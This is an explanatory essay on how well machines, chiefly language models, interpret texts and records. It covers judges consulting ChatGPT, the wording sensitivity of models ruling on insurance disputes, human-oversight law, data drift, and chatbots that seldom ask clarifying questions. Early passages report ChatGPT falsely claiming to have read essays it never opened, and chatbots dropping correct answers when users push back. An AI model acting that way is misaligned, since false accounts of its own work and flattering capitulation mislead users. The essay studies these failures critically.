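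From there Cappelen and Dever follow connections between mental states. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows something also believes it. Answering is an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals. Anyone who accepts the first observation ends up accepting that the system has nearly a whole mind. Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness aside and say the argument does not assume any particular theory of what minds are.

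Proponents of this view have a good reply to critics who point to machines' mistakes. They argue that poor performance is not evidence that a capacity is absent. Children make things up and adults remember events that never happened, but nobody concludes that they have no minds. Similarly, ChatGPT bluffed about Guinzburg's essays, but a student who bluffs about an unread book can usually still read.

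The starting point of this view is its weaker part. As Stone and Stojnić note, people also say that a test "found" something, without meaning that the test was looking. Cappelen and Dever devote a chapter to arguing that talk of ChatGPT's understanding is neither loose nor a pretence. But Guinzburg's conversation shows how simple observation can mislead, because for a while ChatGPT seemed to be reading her essays.

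Stone and Stojnić observe that if ChatGPT says John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference*, and a user replies that it was Gareth Evans, the system accepts the correction and changes its answer. They also cite research by Sharma and others (2024), who found that chatbots frequently give up correct answers when users challenge them. A model that accepts true and false corrections alike is responding to its input without weighing it. A tester therefore has to include some false corrections to tell whether a model does this or lacked only a fact.

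Stone and Stojnić take a middle position. They argue that social convention gives the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" its meaning, whoever or whatever produces it. Many philosophers of language hold instead that words mean something only if a speaker intends to communicate, which would make chatbot output meaningless. Stone and Stojnić regard conventional meaning as a low bar that implies nothing about minds. It does explain how ChatGPT's claim to have read the essays could be false, since a meaningless string of words could not be false. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the larger, continuing dispute to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are.

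The practical test for the clinic is whether the machine reads the patient's score correctly once it has the facts. The clinic can apply this test before philosophers agree on whether machines have minds, because a system without a mind could read the score correctly every time, while a full cognitive agent could misread it, as doctors sometimes do.

### A judge consults ChatGPT

Law is a good place to run that test because lawyers argue in writing about what words mean and usually set out the facts as well. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the American South, considered the case of James Snell, a contractor who had installed a ground-level trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. After a claim over a child's injury, he turned to his insurer, whose policy covered "landscaping" but did not define it.

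Judge Kevin Newsom explained in a separate opinion how he had approached the word "landscaping." He believes that courts should give words their ordinary meaning, so he consulted dictionaries, but he found no single criterion that worked. Requiring landscaping to be natural would exclude walkways, and requiring it to be for appearance would exclude the regrading he had done in his own yard. Photographs of the trampoline did not look like landscaping to him, but he could not say why. Partly as a joke, he wondered aloud how ChatGPT would answer, and a clerk asked it.

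ChatGPT defined landscaping as altering the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes". When asked directly, it answered that installing an in-ground trampoline could count. Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave a less definite answer. Newsom argued that such models could help judges because they are trained on an enormous range of everyday writing, and because attention lets them distinguish a flying bat from a baseball bat. He thought them more practical than surveys of the public. He also acknowledged that their output includes invented facts and that they may under-represent people who write little online. He described his conclusion as a "pretty firm 'maybe'" and proposed using the models alongside dictionaries and other aids.

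ChatGPT's definition may have been less independent than it looked. Snell's lawyers had quoted Wikipedia, which defines landscaping as an activity that "modifies the visible features of an area of land", and ChatGPT's wording is very similar. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) suggest that models asked about meaning probably draw more on what people say about words, in dictionaries and online discussions, than on how people use them. If so, a judge who consults ChatGPT after the dictionaries may be counting the same evidence twice.

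The Eleventh Circuit ruled against Snell because of his insurance application, not because of the meaning of the word. He had stated in the application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law treats it as part of the policy. Newsom's questions to the chatbots had mentioned neither the application nor the Alabama rule. This fits rather well with the view that machines lack only information, although people had to find the document that mattered.

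Newsom returned to the idea that September in *United States v. Deleon*, which concerned the phrase "physically restrained". He put the same question to the models several times to see how the answers varied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Sequel’ Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024). Another judge, Joshua Deahl, included the facts in his question. To test a claim about common knowledge, he asked whether being shut in a car for more than an hour at 98°F (about 37°C) harms a dog, according to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026). Lawyers have not settled whether courts can use language models in this way, and Sandgrund was still examining the question in *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* in August 2026.

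### The same facts in different words

Repeating a question word for word shows how much chance affects the answer, but not whether the answer depends on the phrasing. Purushothama and colleagues report that Jonathan Choi tested the effect of phrasing by generating 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract questions, and found that models were considerably sensitive to it.

Their own experiment covers far more cases, using 138 invented insurance disputes that more than 1,300 Americans had already judged, about 30 to a dispute. In one, a minor accident damages the satellite navigation system in Steve's car. His policy covers "accessories", and the question is whether ordinary speakers would call the system an accessory. The researchers put each dispute to 15 models in nine wordings. Some reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement,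 and some offered options A and B.

A steady reader would give the same verdict under all nine wordings, but this happened in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. With the plainest wording, three models each gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes, which suggests that the facts hardly affected their answers. When one large model, Llama-70B, was asked whether it agreed that "John is not covered" instead of "John is covered", its share of "covered" verdicts changed by 44 percentage points.

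These results count against the idea that a machine lacks only information. All nine wordings contained the same policy and facts, so any change of verdict had to come from the phrasing or the order of the options. A reader has to notice what matters and ignore what does not, and these models were poor at the second task. More input would not obviously help, because a longer file also contains more irrelevant details.

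The test was severe, with one wording asking whether the reader disagrees that John is not covered. The researchers acknowledge that this wording confuses people too. Even when they left out the four most troublesome wordings, the verdicts were unanimous for only a third of the items. The human participants had answered only one form of the question, so their answers cannot be used to measure how consistent people would be across all nine.

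GPT-4 was much more consistent than the other models, and its answers were the closest to people's. It gave the same verdict under at least seven wordings for 125 of the 138 disputes, but under every wording for only five. With the plainest wording, its probabilities accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in how many people said "covered". Even with a cut-off chosen to fit the human answers, they predicted the majority's verdict 83 per cent of the time, while always guessing "covered" would have been right 61 per cent.

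One of its misses concerns Belinda, a sculptor insured against a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". She fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. GPT-4 had every fact that the people surveyed had, but it strongly favoured "covered". Only 17 per cent of the people did, perhaps because they noticed that paint is not water. The question drew attention to the words "internal source", and a bathtub plainly is one, so GPT-4 may have judged whether that phrase applied instead of whether the claim was covered.

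Judging a model by the majority's verdict can hide how divided people are. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out that Newsom's question assumes there is one correct answer, and that most critics have attacked only his further assumption that a model can supply it. If 16 out of 30 people say that a policy covers a claim, people are almost evenly split on its ordinary meaning, but a court that reads a model's confident "yes" will not know this. The court cannot rely on the model's probabilities to reveal the split either, because, as Purushothama and colleagues stress, they measure how likely a word is to come next and are not estimates of confidence.

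How far this applies to current models is uncertain. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the other 14 were open models with at most 70 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training). The researchers chose mostly models with little training beyond the initial training on a large body of text, because Newsom and others had based their argument on the amount of that text. They also took each verdict from the probabilities for the first word of the answer, so no model could reason in writing before answering. Larger models matched people better, which is some reason to expect newer ones to do better still. But a court would need to know how many verdicts would still change in a 2026 system that reasons first, and that can't be worked out from the improvement between small models and GPT-4.

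Lawyers have an interest in the machine's answer. An insurer could try wordings until one produced "not covered" and then show the court only that one. Judges could also be selective, and cynics already accuse them of shopping among dictionaries. Newsom recommends that judges publish their questions and the answers, but publishing the chosen question does not reveal the discarded ones. A court could reduce the problem by fixing a set of wordings in advance and reporting how often the answer changes between them.

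### Knowing what to look for

The main objection to the view that machines lack only information is that when nobody has supplied a fact, an agent can search the records for it only if something prompts it to. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for a thing without knowing what it is. Dreyfus's argument about the bettor raises the same difficulty for machines, since nobody lists the jockey's quarrel among the things to check.

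Arithmetic resolves part of the difficulty. Of the clinic's 1,000 patients with both findings, 100 are fasting, and 5 of those have a kidney disorder. The clinic books a specialist for all 1,000. If it asked each patient about food and booked only those who were eating, it would avoid 95 unnecessary appointments and miss 5 patients who needed one. A system with these figures can calculate whether the question is worth asking before anyone is asked. But it can do so only because somebody has already recorded who was fasting, and it cannot calculate the value of a question it has not identified.

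Language models offer a partial answer to this, because they do not depend on a fixed list of questions. When asked what might explain dizziness and abnormal salts, a model can suggest water tablets, vomiting or too little food, all of which medical texts discuss. The agent can then check each one. A search often begins like this, with a rough idea of the sort of thing that would explain the puzzle, and Meno's question does not account for such partial knowledge.

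People also have to learn what to ask. Medical students do not start out knowing to ask a dizzy patient when she last ate; teachers and patients train them to do it. An experienced doctor's sense of what matters comes largely from such lessons, many of which are written down. The objection therefore shows at most that an interpreter needs the right kind of experience, not that only people know what to look for.

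People do have one practical advantage, because they notice a great deal without looking for it. Suppose the receptionist sees the patient turn down a biscuit and mentions it to the doctor, though neither was investigating the patient's diet. An agent that works from records mostly receives what it requests or what people send it, and nobody records a refused biscuit. The clinic could add cameras and microphones, which would reduce its patients' privacy, but the agent would then have to pick out the refusal from a day of recordings. The insurance experiment gives some reason to doubt that older models could do this, but provides little evidence about newer ones.

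Guinzburg's case is harder to explain by a lack of experience or sensors. She asked the right question, whether ChatGPT was reading her essays, and it still gave the wrong answer. A record of which pages the system had opened would have shown whether it was. Engineers can put such a record into the input and have the surrounding program block comments on pages the system never opened. That would fix this fault without requiring the model to detect anything, but the fix is possible only because people now know to look for the fault.

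## The view that a person must answer for the reading

Many people would object to a machine refusing someone a disability allowance if nobody had to answer for the refusal, even if the machine made fewer mistakes than officials. Suppose an office decides 1,000 claims a month. Its officials misread 80 of the files, and a machine misreads 30 of the same files. If only accuracy mattered, the office should let the machine decide. But these people would object just as much if the machine misread only three files. Similarly, a surgeon has to answer for her operations even if she rarely makes a mistake.

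This view concerns what the office owes to claimants and the public, so better machines do not refute it. Its supporters often fail to distinguish three arguments: that the office owes the claimant reasons, that somebody must be open to blame and correction, and that some readings bind people only if an authorised person makes them. Imagining a machine that reads better than the officials helps to separate these arguments from worries about accuracy, which should then disappear.

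### Reasons for the claimant

People cannot challenge a decision if they do not know why it went against them, as BEUC (2026), a federation of European consumer groups, argues. Suppose the office writes to a claimant, "Refused, because you can walk 200 metres unaided." She can answer that this was true at her assessment in March but she has since had a fall. Without the reason, she might not think to mention the fall. She needs the reason however accurate the machine is on average, because she cannot tell from the average whether hers is one of the 30 misread files.

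*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with AI if they believe those decisions have harmed their health, safety or rights. The organisation that made the decision must tell them what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. In 2025, in a data protection case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that handing over a complex formula is not enough to explain an automated decision.

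None of this requires a person to write the reasons. A language model could write the letter, though it might not report what produced the refusal, just as ChatGPT claimed to have read essays it had never opened. Officials also leave out things that influenced them. The machine is easier to check in one respect, because the office can change 200 metres to 20 in the file and run it again. If the machine still refuses the claim, the letter left something out. This test is harder to run on an official, who might remember the original file.

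Standing by a reason is harder than giving one. If the office refuses one claimant because she can walk 200 metres, another who can walk only 20 may quote the refusal letter and demand different treatment. Her demand works only if the letter binds the office, and a machine-written letter does so only if someone with the authority to bind the office has adopted it. The head of the office could adopt all such letters in advance. So a claimant's right to reasons that the office will stand by does not by itself require a person to read her file.

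### Blame and correction

When a machine misreads a file, engineers can retrain it, give it a missing record or switch it off, but blaming it achieves nothing. An official who misreads a file through carelessness may feel ashamed, apologise and lose a promotion, and that prospect makes other officials careful. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame, because neither the maker nor the user can predict what they will do. But the person who chose to decide claims with an unpredictable machine can answer for that choice.

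As a machine improves, it becomes less fair to blame the official who must approve its readings when one proves wrong, and more of the blame belongs to the managers who bought the machine, tested it and kept it running. The official knows that when he and the machine disagree, it is right more often than he is, so blaming him would punish a sensible habit of deferring to it. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares people in his position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. They take the blame for the failures of a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and its makers.

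### Authority

In *The Concept of Law*, Hart compared courts with the official scorer of a game. The scorer should follow the scoring rule, but his ruling counts even when he gets it wrong. A spectator with better eyesight does not change the score by disagreeing. Similarly, a machine that interprets rules more accurately than a judge cannot decide a case unless someone gives it the authority to.

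In 2025 the Wimbledon tennis championships replaced their line judges with an electronic system, whose calls became official. During one match, staff had switched off part of the system by mistake, and it made no call when a ball landed out. The umpire ordered the players to replay the point, and the club apologised. Although the system was responsible for line calls, a person still had to decide what to do when it failed to make one.

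Whether people should hand over authority to a machine depends on why they held it. California's AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Another new law there stops lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work" to AI, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*. States license doctors and lawyers largely because trained people do the work better than untrained ones. If a machine reliably did the work better than they do, that reason would weaken, and legislators might license the machine.

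Judges and councillors hold authority for other reasons too. People accept their rulings partly because a public procedure put these officials in office and another can remove them. Some rulings, like the park council's on the toy car, settle questions that had no answer before, so accuracy is not at issue. How far a claimant can walk is a question of fact, and the argument from authority gives much less reason to keep a machine from answering it.

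### When a score is already the decision

A company might try to avoid rules on automated decisions by having a person take the final step. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a credit score could be such a decision.

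A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts. But the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that where a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, calculating the score is itself the decision.

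The EU's Court of Justice feared a gap in the law if SCHUFA's credit score did not itself count as a decision. SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score by saying it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The bank should have placed the score in context, but the score almost entirely determined its decision.

The ruling is convincing on those facts, though a high rate of agreement with the score does not always mean that nobody reviewed the cases. Imagine two banks that each refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. At one, a clerk reads every file and finds good reason to approve two, while at the other, a clerk clicks "refuse" without reading and approves two by mistake. The Court did not have to distinguish between the two banks, because the question it received assumed that the lender "draws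 strongly" on the score. A regulator would have to look at what the clerks did to tell the banks apart.

Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, subject to safeguards. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal of 19 November 2025 would amend the article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a compromise text from the Council, where member governments negotiate, appears to have dropped the change.

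### Being able to interpret, and having to check

The AI Act deals with interpretation more directly. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and medical devices. In the text as amended in July 2026, Article 13 requires providers to make these systems clear enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output. The instructions must describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, so the maker of the clinic's software might have to mention fasting.

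Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly and to disregard or reverse it. The system must also be supplied in a form that helps them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine result, or the lack of one, without enough checking. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

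The Act requires that somebody be able to interpret and override the results, but it does not generally require anyone to read each result before it takes effect. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

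These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems in fields such as employment and credit, but amendments known as the AI Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments do not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86. But according to the law firm Steptoe, they do postpone the section that classifies systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how much anyone can use that right before the new dates.

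The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* exempts systems already in use unless their design changes significantly, but gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make theirs comply. If the benefits office installs its machine in late 2026 and doesn't change its design, the office could use it for more than three years before the Act requires anyone there to be able to interpret its results.

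An American health rule goes further and requires a person to check certain machine translations. Under *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, in the federal government's online code (eCFR), a qualified human translator must review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the language is complex, technical or non-literal. A court struck down other parts of the wider regulation in October 2025, but the US health department's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force.

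Suppose the clinic writes "Fast from midnight before Tuesday's blood test", and the software translates "fast" as "hurry". A translator would catch the mistake. But if the clinic has since moved the test to Friday, even a correct translation sends the patient on the wrong day. A translator who sees only the letter would approve it. The rule ensures that someone checks the wording, but the letter may still be wrong for the patient without anyone checking.

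California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", which the Act does not define, a person must corroborate the decision. Employers may not use a result that that person cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

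*California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, also in the National Law Review, gives the example of software that reads timecards and identifies an employee as chronically absent. The reviewer checks the employee's file and finds that he is on protected leave. The software may have counted the days correctly, but the employer cannot use its result. However, the Act lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with either the data behind the result or other relevant information. A reviewer who looked only at the timecards would confirm the absences and might satisfy the wording of the Act without learning about the leave.

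### Green's criticism

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded from earlier research that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make bad systems easier to adopt, because an agency that could not defend a faulty algorithm on its merits can point to the person overseeing it. If the algorithm then does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

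Later evidence mostly supports him. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, using a system that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Many states expect a doctor to examine a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and formally a doctor had done so. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

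*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), an experiment by the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested oversight more directly. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory system or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow both, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The experiment covered only one kind of failure in two kinds of work, and people may be better at noticing an odd individual case than a pattern of bias across many.

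Organisations can also comply with an oversight rule only on paper. An employer could show its overseers a slide about automation bias and record that they are aware of it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a trade-off for regulators between simple checklists, which may not reveal whether oversight works, and experiments with real overseers, which take much more effort and depend on the setting. Green's criticism applies to any law whose enforcers rely only on checklists.

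### What a real review takes

Defenders of human review can answer that the Cigna doctors hardly reviewed anything. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 do not count a token gesture as human involvement. They require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data, which in practice takes time.

If an official needs 20 minutes to read a benefits file, reading 1,000 files a month takes about 333 hours. An office that gives the job to one person working 150 hours a month allows only nine minutes a file, which forces the official to skim.

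More time does little to help a reviewer who has only the information the machine had. The official needs to be able to phone the claimant, who may mention the fall, or ask her doctor for a newer letter. Even officials who have the power to refuse the machine's result will learn to approve it if their manager counts approvals as finished work but makes them explain the delay each time they reverse a result. Participants in the European experiment said in interviews that they put their company's interests before fairness. An office could require a short written reason for approvals as well as reversals, so that approving the machine's result is no longer easier.

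Even a real review can make the results worse. Suppose the officials have all the time they need and reverse 60 of the machine's 1,000 readings. If 15 of those were wrong and 45 were right, the number of misread files rises from 30 to

30 − 15 + 45 = 60.

That is fewer than the 80 files that officials misread alone, but twice as many as the machine misreads alone. Someone who values answerability for its own sake may accept this. The 45 people in whose files the officials introduced errors could fairly ask why the office did not find a less harmful way to answer for its decisions, such as reviewing only the doubtful files.

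### Whether an institution could answer instead

Green would move the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for the task and produce evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case.

Institutions already answer for machine results that no employee wrote. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him.

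The GDPR also allows a company to answer for all its automated decisions while a person reads only the contested ones. When the company makes such a decision because a contract requires it or the customer has consented, the customer has the right to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

The benefits office could work this way if the law authorised it. Suppose that all 30 of the machine's misreadings are wrongful refusals, that 12 of those claimants complain, and that officials correct those 12. Then 18 mistakes remain, compared with 60 when officials reviewed every file. But those 18 people may not have complained because they were too ill to write or assumed the office was right, and a system that waits for complaints serves them badly. To look for them, officials could reread a random sample of refusals. If the machine refused 400 claims, a sample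 of 100 would include four or five of the 18 on average, enough to suggest that there were more.

A fine on the office may not affect anyone who made a decision there, so a named manager should also answer for choosing the machine and keeping it in use. That would meet the demands for reasons and for someone to blame without requiring a person to read every file. It would not be enough for a criminal verdict or any other ruling that the law reserves for a particular person.

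The manager would also have to find out quickly when circumstances change. If the government alters the walking test on 1 May and nobody updates the machine, officials who reread a sample at the end of the month will find the mistake after four weeks of wrong letters.

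## Whether a machine can tell that its context has changed

The benefits office sent out four weeks of wrong letters because its machine did not detect the new walking test on 1 May. The machine could not have detected it from the claimants' files. People who applied in May could walk about as far as those who applied in April, and their doctors wrote the same sorts of letters. Only the decision that the government required for a given file had changed. A machine can detect a change only if the change affects something it receives, so whether it detects a new rule depends largely on what people send it after the rule changes.

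### Inputs, outcomes and the link between them

Statisticians describe such changes with two letters. X stands for the inputs, meaning everything the machine receives about a case, and Y for the outcome it has to predict. P(X) describes how common each kind of input is, and P(Y) how common each outcome is. P(Y given X) describes how common each outcome is among cases with the same inputs. Software that learns from past cases estimates P(Y given X), and people then apply the estimate to new cases. All three can change:

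- P(X): a retirement home opens near the clinic, and the average patient is suddenly ten years older. If patients of each age with each blood result are as likely as before to have a kidney disorder, the scores stay correct, provided the software learned from enough old people. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
- P(Y): flu spreads through the town. Flu causes the same symptoms as ever, but far more of the clinic's patients have it. This is label shift.
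- P(Y given X): the government alters the walking test, and the same file now calls for a different decision. This is concept drift.

The kinds of shift overlap. During the epidemic more patients cough, so P(X) also changes, and a patient with a cough is more likely to have flu, so P(Y given X) changes too. In label shift, the symptoms that go with each illness, P(X given Y), stay the same.

A program can detect covariate shift by comparing this month's inputs with last year's, without knowing how any case turned out. It cannot detect the new walking test this way, because the inputs have not changed. To detect that change, somebody has to supply fresh outcomes, such as the decisions officials reach when they reread a sample of cases.

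The kind of change also depends on what the clinic records. The fasting diet that caught on in the town made a kidney disorder less common among patients with both findings. If the clinic's form has no box for fasting, the diet changes P(Y given X), and a monitor can't detect this from the inputs. If the form has one, the diet changes P(X), and a monitor would detect within days that many more patients were ticking the box.

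New data on outcomes often arrives late, and some never arrives. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A clinic that tests only the patients its software flags will not find out which patients the software missed.

### The same flag among fewer sick patients

Suppose the clinic's software flags patients for the kidney disorder with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity. That means it flags 90 of every 100 patients who have the disorder, and does not flag 90 of every 100 who don't. On a kidney ward, 20 per cent of patients have the disorder, so the chance that a flagged patient has it is

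(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18/0.26, or about 69 per cent.

The clinic then runs the same software on everyone who comes in for a flu jab, of whom 2 per cent have the disorder. Now the chance is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.018/0.116, or about 16 per cent.

The software works as well at the flu clinic as it did on the ward. In both places a flag multiplies the odds of the disorder by nine, from 1:4 to 9:4 on the ward and from 1:49 to 9:49 among people having flu jabs. But a doctor who has learned on the ward that most flagged patients are ill, and assumes the same at the flu clinic, will be wrong about most flagged patients there.

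The software could pick up a trace of this change. On the ward it flagged 260 of every 1,000 patients, and now it flags 116. If its sensitivity and specificity have not changed, it can work out how common the disorder has become:

(0.116 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.02.

But a different event would also produce 116 flags. Suppose the software stayed on the ward, but the laboratory began reporting a blood value in new units, and the software now catches only 18 per cent of the patients with the disorder.

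| Per 1,000 patients | Ward | Flu clinic | Ward, after the laboratory's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 180 | 18 | 36 |
| Well but flagged | 80 | 98 | 80 |
| All flagged | 260 | 116 | 116 |
| Ill but not flagged | 20 | 2 | 164 |

Software cannot determine from the number of flags alone whether the disorder has become rare or the software has started missing most cases. Doctors could find out by testing just 50 patients it had not flagged. They would expect to find about nine with the disorder after the laboratory's change, and probably none at the flu clinic.

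### Predictions that change what they predict

A machine result can itself change the context. Suppose the clinic posts a forecast each morning of how many people will walk in that day, and some people stay at home when the forecast is high. If the forecast is f, let the number who come be

60 − f/2.

When the clinic forecasts 60, only 30 people come. The software learns from this and forecasts 30 for the next day, when 45 come. Its next forecasts are 45, 37.5 and about 41, and they settle at 40, where the forecast matches the number of people who come.

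Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative if using them changes the outcomes they predict. Let D(θ) be the data that arise once people use a model θ. The model is stable if no other model has a lower average error on D(θ). In the example, 40 is the stable forecast because retraining the software on the resulting attendance would produce 40 again.

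They also proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if people respond weakly enough to the predictions and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved. If people respond more strongly, retraining may never reach a stable point. Suppose a forecast of f brought in 100 − 1.5f people. A forecast of 40 would still be stable, but a forecast of 44 would bring in 34 people, the next forecast of 34 would bring in 49, and the swings would keep growing.

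Stable predictions can also do harm. Suppose a bank charges borrowers more interest the riskier it thinks they are, and the extra interest makes some of them default. If the bank predicts a risk of r, let the share who default be 10 per cent + r/2. A prediction of 20 per cent is then stable, because every year the bank predicts that 20 per cent will default and 20 per cent do. A monitor that compared predictions with outcomes would detect no error, although the bank's own pricing causes half of the defaults. The bank could discover this only by lending to some similar people at a lower rate.

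### Assistants that do not ask

In conversation the context can change with every sentence, and people keep up by checking what others mean. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) was an early attempt to measure whether language models do the same. It compared what people and models said at the same points in conversations, such as those between mental health supporters and people seeking help. The models' replies were 77.5 per cent less likely than people's to contain a clarifying question or similar check, according to *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of political questions that contain false assumptions. If an assistant answers such a question without objecting, the false assumption becomes part of what it and the user take as agreed.

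*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines real conversations with OpenAI's models and Microsoft's Bing Chat, along with an older set in which a person played the assistant. A language model labelled each turn. Users asked for clarification in 6 per cent of their turns with the chatbots, and the chatbots asked for it in 2 per cent of theirs. The chatbots supplied more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of their turns. Users reworded a request or corrected a misunderstanding in about 23 per cent of their turns, compared with 7 per cent in the conversations between people.

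The people who played the assistant also asked for clarification in only 2 per cent of their turns, so the machines' figure of 2 per cent is weaker evidence against machines than it looks. The people were handling simpler requests, such as bookings, and may have had less to clarify. The difference in the need for corrections is stronger evidence. Problems also tended to persist. In one of the two sets of chatbot conversations, 12 per cent of users' first messages showed signs of an earlier failure, but the chance rose to 30 per cent for a message that followed one with such signs.

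Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 real opening requests, some of which needed a question in return. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded correctly 23 per cent of the time on average, when guessing would have scored 33. They were right in 96 per cent of the cases that needed no question and about 2 per cent of the rest. The test is somewhat harsh, since it requires a question in reply to "What causes tailbone pain?", which many doctors would begin by answering. Still, a small model scored 54 per cent once a second program predicted which requests would cause trouble and told the model to ask, so models can ask when prompted.

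Newer systems ask clarifying questions more often, but not always about what the user left out. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for users who leave out some of what they want. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent. No other model exceeded 5 per cent. Across the whole test, the models asked 609 questions, of which 24 per cent were about something the user had left out and 53 per cent were about something the user had already stated.

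### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often don't state everything they want at the start. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when users give their requirements bit by bit. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving elementary maths problems, and split each into pieces. A program playing the user revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, so an assistant might answer that he needs three hours. A later message adds that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours.

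All 15 models did worse when they received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once, by 39 per cent on average. They kept 95 per cent of their original score when all the pieces came in one message, so splitting the instruction had not removed anything important. With the pieces in separate messages, the models' best attempts were only moderately worse, but their results became erratic. Over ten runs of the same conversation, the gap between a model's good and bad runs averaged about 50 points out of 100.

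The models tended to answer too early, filling gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong answers. Models that reason at length before replying did no better, and their longer replies left room for more assumptions. The scoring did not exaggerate the problem, because a model could answer after every message and only its best answer counted, as Laban and colleagues point out in the version published in 2026. The simulated users were unusually cooperative, since they never changed their minds and always eventually supplied everything the model needed.

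Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39 to 33 per cent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python programming. The comparison is approximate because the article describes the loss relative to results when all the pieces were given in one message, whereas the original 39 per cent was relative to results with the original instruction.

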